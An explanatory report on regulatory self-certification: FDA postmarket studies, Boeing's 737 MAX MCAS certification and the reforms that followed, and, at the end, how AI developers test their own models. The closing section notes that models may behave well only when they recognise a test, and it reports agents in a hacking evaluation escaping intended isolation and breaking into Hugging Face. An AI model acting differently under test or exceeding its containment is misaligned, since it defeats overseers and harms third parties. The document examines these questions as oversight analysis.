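Longer trials before approval would catch more dangers, but patients would wait longer for drugs that work. If a drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, two more years of testing would mean 10,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented. The Cato Institute's worry about over-cautious regulators applies here too. President Trump has argued that slow approval hurts patients (Fortune, 2017). Michael Carome of the advocacy group Public Citizen replied that the process was "already too fast".

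The harm from delaying a drug depends on what patients can take in the meantime. Vioxx relieved pain no better than older drugs, so waiting for a heart trial would mainly have hurt people at high risk of stomach bleeding. Delay could do far more harm to patients with a fatal disease and no treatment. *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval* (Craven, 2025) reports that some doctors argue that lowering the standard of proof would not help those patients either, because they need evidence to choose well.

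Approval is also only part of the wait for a new drug. AJMC (2026) reports that in the United States and three European countries, the median time from a drug's first tests in humans to insurance coverage changed little over the past decade. The argument from delay is weaker against the disclosure rules, since posting results a year after a trial ends does not hold up a drug.

Post-approval studies are a compromise between approving a drug quickly and waiting for more proof. Before 2007 they were largely voluntary, and companies never did many of them, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). After the studies became compulsory, companies still never started 20 percent of the 614 that the FDA required in 2009 and 2010, and delayed another 9 percent, The Rheumatologist reported. By 2017 the agency had warned companies over such studies but had not fined any, according to RAPS's *FDA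 disputes article*.

Newer evidence is mixed. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes 2026 research finding that sponsors had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. But Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) reports that many studies were behind schedule or overdue. Both can be true, because a study can finish years late and still count as complete.

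Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, tested whether the FDA acted sooner on dangerous drugs after the Act. They followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 and timed the first withdrawal, new boxed warning (the most prominent kind) or other safety announcement. After adjusting for differences between the drugs, they found no statistically significant change. Their best estimate was that the first action came 60 percent sooner, but the data were compatible with anything from 85 percent sooner to 7 percent later, so a large benefit is still possible. Among drugs that needed action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

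Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, shows the risk to patients when a required safety study runs late. Some of the FDA's experts opposed its approval in 2021, partly because the manufacturer had supplied limited safety data. The agency approved it on condition that the company run a further study of safety risks, including liver damage. By autumn 2025, according to Hilzenrath, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

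## How did Boeing's flight-control software pass certification?

Unlike the FDA, the FAA delegates part of its evaluation to the manufacturer's employees, and it approved the 737 MAX under this arrangement in March 2017. The aircraft carried new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. By March 2019, false sensor readings had triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

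The official inquiries agree on most of the facts about how MCAS won approval. They disagree about how far delegation was to blame.

### Who makes which finding

Before a company can sell a new airliner, it needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of the design. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that for a new version of an old aircraft, the company can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate. The agency then concentrates on what has changed. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, so Boeing applied for an amendment in 2012.

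Boeing then drew up certification plans. Each plan covered part of the aircraft, listed the safety rules that applied and set out how Boeing would show that the part met them. The FAA decided which plans its own engineers would handle and which it would delegate to Boeing's ODA unit. For delegated work, Boeing's designers produced the evidence. An authorised representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allowed to act on its behalf, then decided whether the evidence satisfied the rules.

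The FAA says it delegates routine, well-established tasks so that its own staff can concentrate on safety-critical and novel ones. But it relies largely on the manufacturer to learn which features are critical or novel. If a company describes a new system as a small change to an old one, the FAA is therefore more likely to delegate checking it.

Legally, authorised representatives act independently of their employer when making findings for the FAA, and the agency can reverse their decisions or withdraw their authority at any time. The FAA describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company, but its lead administrator was Beth Pasztor, a Boeing vice-president. ODA replaced a system in which the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with its specialists. Under ODA, the representatives answered to Boeing managers. The FAA office in Seattle that mainly oversees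 Boeing's airliner business had about 40 staff in 2021.

Early in the MAX's certification, FAA engineers decided which technical assessments to delegate and which they thought were too critical to delegate. *Delegated to Boeing*, a press account based partly on interviews with FAA technical experts, reports that managers then pressed the engineers to speed up. The MAX was nine months behind its competitor, the Airbus A320neo. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification plans, according to the inspector general's count reported in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

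The New York Times reported in July 2019, citing an FAA official, that Boeing was certifying 96 percent of its own work by 2018. Unlike the 87 percent, this often-quoted figure describes the company's work in general, in the year after the FAA approved the MAX. Neither figure is a good measure of risk, since a plan for cabin fittings can count for as much as one for flight controls. The 87 percent matters mainly because it included the plans that covered MCAS.

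### What MCAS was for

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to lift the nose when it was already high. This changed how the aircraft handled as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, and Boeing had to correct the difference to meet the FAA's rules.

MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, activated when the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, became too steep. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing expected this to happen only rarely.

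The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight. Pilots could bring the nose back up with switches on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds later and repeat the cycle for as long as the false reading lasted. To stop it, the pilots had to cut the electric power to the stabiliser with two other switches.

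After the crashes, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the system's authority over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. Boeing had made choices about each during certification.

### How one sensor came to be enough

American certification guidance sorts failures by how bad their effects would be, and allows the worse ones to happen less often:

| Class of hazard | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
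|---|---|---|
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people; the crew may not cope | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion |

The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

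Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Because its analysis did not treat the risk as catastrophic, its engineers could design MCAS to rely on one sensor, according to the inspector general's findings reported in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020).

An invented failure rate shows how much depended on this rating. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that relies on it would just meet the limit for a major hazard, but would exceed the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. If the system acted only when two sensors agreed, and the sensors failed independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour would be

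1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

which is within the strictest limit. Boeing had already fitted the second sensor, so it could have used this protection without adding another.

The "major" rating depended in turn on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it within seconds, and FAA guidance allowed four seconds for this. But in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found this test result repeated in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018.

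At least four authorised representatives knew of the simulator result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share the documents. The committee accepted that no rule required disclosure, but called the silence "inexcusable".

The slow response came from a professional test pilot, and there was little reason to expect an airline crew that had never heard of MCAS to react faster. Although one response does not show how most pilots would react, it was a good reason to run more tests or to check whether the hazard rating would change if pilots took ten seconds instead of four.

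Boeing's tests also made the pilots' task too easy. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in September 2019 that Boeing had simulated the movement of the stabiliser without the sensor fault that would cause it. A bad sensor would also set off false warnings about speed, height and an approaching stall, and pilots would have to work out what was wrong while dealing with those warnings.

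In 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the aircraft with the single-sensor design anyway.

### A stronger system and a shorter manual

The MAX first flew in January 2016. Flight tests showed that it also needed help at low speed to meet the rules on stalls. On 30 March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser.

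The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the original safety analysis gave a limit of about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation, but that the final version of the software allowed 2.5 degrees, about four times as much. The stabiliser could move a little less than five degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could take it from neutral to about its limit.

Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. An FAA spokesman later defended this to the New York Times by saying that the change did not affect the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruising, and that aircraft often need larger control movements at low speed. The second point is correct, because slower air pushes less on the stabiliser. But an aircraft that has just taken off is slow and has little height in which to recover, and in both crashes the trouble began soon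 after take-off.

Teal told the House committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers. If his account is right, the person who approved the redesign at Boeing knew less about it than some of the representatives acting for the FAA.

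Hours after the redesign was approved, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

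Boeing had a financial reason to keep the manual simple. It wanted pilots of earlier 737s to move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

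In June 2013 Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to call it an addition to the speed trim system, and an authorised representative agreed. The description had some technical basis, since the speed trim system was an existing feature that also moved the stabiliser, part of the tail. But Boeing's recorded reason for choosing the description was to avoid closer examination, and a feature that can overpower the crew should be examined closely whatever it is called.

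Boeing defended leaving MCAS out of the manual by arguing that pilots did not need to know why the stabiliser was moving. They already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moved when it should not, and the two switches used in that procedure would also stop movement caused by MCAS. This defence depends on pilots recognising the problem in time, which the 2012 simulator test had put in doubt.

Another warning came from an authorised representative after a test flight in June 2016, when MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. The representative's concerns included the effect of false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could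 end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

### What reached the FAA

The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they were unaware of the change. Boeing therefore did not hide the redesign from the whole agency, but the FAA had no reliable way to pass the information from one office to the people in others who most needed it.

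In September 2016, six months after the redesign, the FAA delegated to Boeing the certification of the flight-control computer, including the logic that ran MCAS. Boeing did not send the agency its formal risk assessments of MCAS until that November and the following January. FAA managers told the inspector general that companies often submit such assessments near the end of certification. But the FAA had given up the detailed checking before it received the formal assessments, which it could have used to decide whether to keep that work.

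The FAA did not receive a full account of how MCAS worked until January 2019, three months after the first crash. In May 2019, the agency's acting head, Dan Elwell, acknowledged to Congress that both Boeing and the FAA had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical.

### Two crashes and a forecast

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention in the maintenance log that they had used the cut-off switches.

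The aircraft took off again the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew fought it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

Boeing designed the MAX to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, less than a fifth of the fleet. A working alert might have helped the mechanics and crews. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and, with the agreement of an authorised representative, planned to fix it in 2020.

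Boeing blamed its software supplier for the faulty alert, although Boeing had tested and approved the software itself. The inspector general found that Boeing never formally notified the FAA or its customers of the problem, but did mention it in revised certification documents that October. The FAA said that its safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to deliver it working because it was part of the approved design.

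Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered American airlines to adopt instructions for dealing with repeated nose-down commands. Its analysts estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit of one death per ten million, and about 15 crashes over the life of the whole MAX fleet. The agency concluded that Boeing had to redesign MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying because it judged that the new instructions would control the risk until July 2019.

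On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. One sensor had indicated that the nose was pointing up at about 75 degrees, while the other showed a normal climb. MCAS activated four times. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required, but could not move it by hand.

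China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA had correctly forecast the danger of the software, but in keeping the aircraft flying, it relied on pilots to compensate for the flaw, as Boeing had in its original assessment.

The airlines and crews may share some of the responsibility. Lion Air's mechanic offered photographs as proof of his repair, but Indonesian investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. American investigators argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by fully following the existing procedures. But the captains on both flights had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. If crews with captains this experienced could lose control this way, Boeing's assumption about pilots was unsafe, even if a better crew might have survived.

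### Pressure on the representatives

In 2016, while Boeing was still certifying the MAX, the FAA found evidence that the company was putting undue pressure on its authorised representatives. When Boeing surveyed them, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The inspector general noted that a quarter of respondents had felt such pressure from outside their direct line of management.

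These shares cover only the representatives who answered, some of whom worked on other aircraft. Representatives with a complaint may have been more likely to respond, and those who feared reprisals less likely. The survey therefore shows that the problem was common enough to need fixing, but it does not show how often pressure changed a safety finding.

Boeing's ODA unit carried out seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019. None found violations of FAA rules on undue pressure, but one found that staff lacked confidence in the reporting process. The FAA began formal action against Boeing in November 2018, citing five cases in which representatives had alleged interference, conflicting duties or undue pressure.

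Pressure is only one possible reason the representatives failed to tell the FAA about MCAS. The House committee found four cases on the MAX programme in which representatives had failed to serve the agency's interests, but conceded that some of these cases broke no rule. The representative who agreed to the 2013 description of MCAS may have shared his colleagues' view of it. A rule against interference protects representatives who want to object, but it can't make them notice a danger that all their colleagues have accepted.

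### What the inquiries blamed

The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and said that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee the company. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, including on lightning protection for another airliner, the 787. On this evidence, returning more decisions to the FAA would not have been enough.

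In *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020), the committee's senior Republicans instead said that the FAA had followed its certification process, but that Boeing and the agency had to re-examine the assumptions behind their decisions.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, the flight-control software, because communication was poor and FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft. The auditors concluded that the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) structure did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. The FAA accepted all 14 of their recommendations.

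In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA had delegated too much of the MAX's certification and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete system, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. But the panel wanted to improve the existing arrangements instead of replacing them. It recommended that the FAA become involved earlier, check whether its Boeing office had enough expertise and make sure that representatives could speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

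The Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020), appointed by the transportation secretary, was the most favourable to the system. It found delegation appropriate and effective, though it wanted ODA units to be completely independent when acting for the FAA. It also concluded that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have brought more scrutiny or made the plane safer.

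The special committee's conclusion about a new certificate is plausible, since a full certification could have relied on the same hazard rating and assumption about pilots. The four-second figure was in FAA guidance, so an FAA engineer working only from Boeing's submissions might well have accepted the design too. Delegation mattered more because at least four of the representatives acting for the FAA had the simulator result, and one had recognized the danger of repeated activation and false readings. If they had worked for the agency, people inside it would already have known of the warnings, though the redesign shows that information could still fail to spread within the agency.

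Government staff can also lose their independence when they do certification work themselves. In December 2020, the Republican majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests during the MAX's recertification. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The original approval had relied on a wrong assumption about that reaction time. Congress passed a law that month making it illegal to interfere with ODA staff.

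Boeing maintained that the MAX had complied with FAA regulations, and the inspector general's finding about the process gives that claim some support. But compliance is a weak defence when Boeing itself supplied the hazard assessment that determined which requirements applied.

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS, a deception that led to the software being left out of manuals and training materials. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Boeing kept to the terms. The Justice Department said the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it, a much narrower judgement than the House committee's.

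A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022. Two years later the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the settlement. The two sides then reached a new agreement, and a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025.

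## What changed in aircraft certification after the 737 MAX crashes?

Congress kept delegation but changed what a manufacturer must tell the FAA, and gave the agency more control over the people who act on its behalf inside companies such as Boeing. The main reform, the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), deals mostly with how the FAA approves a design. The next serious failure, in which a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, came from the factory.

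### What a manufacturer must disclose

When Boeing's test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, no rule required the company to tell the FAA. The Act now requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command. They must also disclose any case where the aircraft's handling meets the rules only with the help of software. MCAS fits both descriptions, so Boeing would now have to disclose it regardless of the hazard rating the company gave it.

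Throughout certification, a manufacturer must also report any change or discovery that would materially alter what it told the FAA. This requirement would cover the March 2016 redesign that made MCAS stronger. A company updating an old aircraft must list every new or changed system in a single document at the start, and the FAA must check at several later stages whether any system has become novel or unusual. Pilots' manuals must describe systems like MCAS and explain what to do when they fail.

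A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Boeing stood to lose far more than that on its Southwest contract if the FAA had required simulator training. The risk of prosecution may deter a company more, since Boeing paid a far larger penalty in its 2021 settlement over MCAS.

### Realistic pilots

Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS depended on the assumption that pilots would react within seconds. Under the Act, the FAA must review and validate such assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings about a critical design feature, meaning one whose failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. The Act makes an exception for routine tasks.

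Boeing had rated MCAS only "major", one step below hazardous, so a mistaken rating could still keep a dangerous feature outside the rule. Another provision partly closes this gap. Under it, the FAA must require a safety assessment of every significant change to an existing airliner, and FAA staff must review each assessment along with its data and assumptions.

The Act also requires manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' reaction times on tests or other technical evidence. The FAA must evaluate new airliners with pilots from the airlines that will fly them, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these pilots must have a range of experience. Manufacturers may no longer offer rebates tied to pilot training, like the one Boeing offered Southwest.

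Congress has relaxed one of the Act's requirements. Starting in December 2022, the Act barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner without a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements to the MAX fleet. Supporters argued that pilots who move between versions are safer if the cockpits work alike. The argument has some merit, but a similar wish to keep the MAX close to earlier 737s had led Boeing to play down MCAS.

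### The people who act for the FAA

Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a design company's ODA unit. It has 30 days to decide and can withdraw its approval at any time. It must also assign its own specialists to advise and monitor representatives at large manufacturers. Neither the company nor the agency may stop a representative from talking to FAA staff. These provisions restore some of the direct contact between representatives and the FAA that the ODA system had weakened.

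Boeing's representatives had reported undue pressure, so the Act makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work for the FAA. Interference means "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats, or giving representatives other duties that conflict with their work for the agency. Representatives report interference to an office in their own company, which investigates and passes the results to the FAA.

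In September 2022 the FAA issued a policy requiring companies to monitor and investigate all allegations of interference and to train representatives in the new rules. It also gave representatives a clear way to speak to FAA certification officials at any time, so those who distrust the company's investigators don't have to depend on them. In May 2024 Congress added annual ethics training for representatives, according to *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*.

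Because the FAA's own managers had also pushed to certify the MAX quickly, Congress banned the agency from paying staff bonuses for meeting certification deadlines. It also repealed parts of a 2018 law that required the FAA to streamline certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

Two further reforms apply beyond the ODA unit. Manufacturers and their suppliers may no longer fire employees for reporting safety violations. Manufacturers must also adopt a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards and reducing the risk from them. It must include confidential reporting by employees and a way for airlines and pilots to report whether the assumptions behind a design prove correct in service. After the Lion Air crash, such feedback could have forced Boeing to re-examine its assumption about pilots. The Act called for a final rule on these systems by about January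 2023, but the FAA only proposed one that month and issued the final version in April 2024.

### How other regulators handled it

Delegation works differently in Europe, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a manufacturer's design organisation as a whole. The company's verification engineers check the designers' work, the company declares that the aircraft complies, and EASA decides which parts to examine itself. The verification engineers do not represent the regulator, so they do not face the divided loyalty that Boeing's representatives did. But EASA still depends on the company's evidence. Brazil's regulator can also approve design organisations, and it accredits individual engineers.

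Foreign regulators had largely relied on the FAA's original approval of the MAX, but they were more cautious about letting it fly again. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to activate only once for each genuine event. The Congressional Research Service says that regulators in Brazil, Canada, Europe and Britain generally followed the FAA's lead. The Brazilian airline Gol flew the first passengers on 9 December, and Canada and the European Union approved the aircraft in January 2021.

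After the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again, other regulators made their own decisions. EASA did its own review and flight tests, which covered the whole flight-control system as well as MCAS. It let pilots switch off a false stall warning that shakes the control column, because the shaking could distract them in an emergency. It also banned use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Canada took a similar approach to the stall warning. China waited longest, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

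These reviews gave Boeing's revised design a check that neither the company nor the FAA controlled. But they came after two crashes, when every regulator had a strong reason to look closely. EASA cannot repeat that effort for every foreign aircraft without duplicating much of the FAA's work.

### Did the pressure stop?

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff, appeared a year after the Act. Its seven whistleblowers had worked for Boeing, the FAA or the engine maker GE Aviation. Richard Kucera, a former GE engineer, said he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing them to pass those tests, a conflict of duties that the Act counts as interference.

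The committee's staff also found the FAA slow to carry out the law. The agency had missed a September 2021 deadline to review whether it had enough technical staff. Its Seattle office had only 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, or one for every 60. With so few people, the agency would struggle to use the extra information the Act entitled it to.

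Accounts from seven people who came forward with complaints can't show how common these problems were. Much of their experience also predated the Act, and FAA approval of individual representatives had not yet begun. The report is better evidence of slow implementation than of whether the reforms worked.

A panel ordered by the Act provided a stronger test. Its 24 members included people from NASA, the FAA, unions, airlines and other manufacturers. They could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. The FAA should have convened the panel within 30 days of the law's passage, but the panel first met in March 2023. Over the following year it held more than 250 interviews, reviewed seven surveys and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

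The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Many employees did not know how the company's safety programmes worked, and some doubted that its main reporting system would keep them anonymous. Managers could end up investigating safety reports from employees whose pay they set, which made some employees hesitate to report.

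Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit, and the panel agreed this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still influence representatives' salaries and layoff order. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently towards them or changed their assignments when they had not requested it. A disappointing pay rise could discourage a representative as effectively as a threat, but the law's ban on "blatant or egregious" behaviour would not easily cover it.

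The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its reforms had improved the unit's performance. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the results. The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual bonus awards for 2022.

The panel expected Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, so it counted missing evidence against the company. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, managers had asked Thiokol's engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail. The panel relied mainly on interviews and document reviews, so it could establish that people feared retaliation but not how often retaliation occurred. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations that September, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

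A later case shows that open pressure had not disappeared either. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Congress had outlawed interference by supervisors almost three years before the earliest violation.

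### A panel without bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The plug, which fills the space for an unused emergency exit, was missing four bolts that should have held it in place. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it so that others could repair rivets, and nobody had recorded the job or put the bolts back.

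In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also found that the FAA had contributed, because its inspections and audits had not made Boeing correct repeated problems with how it recorded the removal of parts.

The door-plug accident is weak evidence about how well most of the 2020 Act works. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a company to build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was a flaw in the design, so every MAX had it. The door plug was safe as designed, but Boeing did not put the bolts back on one aircraft, an error that better disclosure about flight-control software could not have prevented.

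Some parts of the Act do apply to factories. It set a fine of up to $1 million for each aircraft that a manufacturer presents for certification without following the approved design, and safety management systems also cover production. The accident shows that Boeing's existing efforts had not fixed a known weakness, but it does not show that compulsory safety management systems fail, because the FAA had not yet issued its final rule on them when the plug blew out.

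### Who signs for each aircraft?

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults. The FAA therefore had sole authority to certify the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that Boeing completed in 2023. The final inspection did not reveal that bolts were missing, because the cabin wall hid the place where they belonged. An independent inspector at the end of the production line can't see everything that workers did earlier.

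The agency used similar reasoning when it began to return Boeing's authority. From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, with the agency issuing them in the other weeks. It said a review of production quality supported the change and that its inspectors could spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. It also planned to check whether employees could report problems without fear of retribution. In May 2025, the agency had already renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority for three years.

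On 17 July 2026 the FAA returned to Boeing the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, effective three days later. The agency had compared eight months of results and found similar production quality whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

Alternating weeks allowed a better comparison than Boeing's record before and after the change, because the FAA and Boeing were certifying aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and it had a strong incentive to be careful while the return of its full authority depended on the results. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures for the number or seriousness of the faults, so outsiders cannot judge how similar the results were.

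The expert panel's findings justify caution about the decision because the employees who now sign the certificates still work for a company where representatives had feared for their pay and prospects. The FAA can argue that signing the certificates itself did not prevent the door-plug accident and that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production. The FAA's comparison supports returning the final inspection to Boeing, but it did not test whether the company's representatives would stand up to their managers over a dangerous design.

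## Who checks an AI developer's claim that its model is aligned?

The FAA must approve an airliner's design before Boeing can sell it, even when Boeing's own staff do most of the checking. American AI developers need no such approval from a regulator. They choose most of the tests for a new model, run them, grade the results and decide whether to release it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European law, but the methods it describes are the company's own.

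In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 and judged that neither model in the update reached the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, so it applied the same safeguards as before. Alignment is harder to test than a capability such as self-improvement, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

### Testing by agreement

Outside assessors take part when a developer invites them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how this worked before embedded assessments began. Some organisations ran their own tests on early versions of a model, sometimes with access to its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods or tried tasks from their own fields.

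Outside reviewers can change how a developer tests its model, even when they rely on the developer to run the experiments. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, it trained a deliberately dangerous version to estimate the worst a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so the reviewers commented on OpenAI's procedure and results instead. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the advice.

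The assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI published extracts from its contracts. One extract requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. It also treats as confidential the outputs of unreleased models and anything assessors discover by using them. Another makes the terms of the contract confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and correct errors, and several critical-risk assessments have appeared after such a review. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI has used its approval power to block an unwelcome finding.

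In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own alignment tests on each other's models, as OpenAI reported that August. A rival has little reason to be lenient, but both companies tested models that were already public, so the results could not have delayed a release.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and products. Developers that allowed more access usually did so through one-off contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could substantially influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what was published. The paper rates the best existing practice at the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from more auditing, but OpenAI's contract extracts support much of the paper's description.

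### A break-in and a shelved model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate them, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible.

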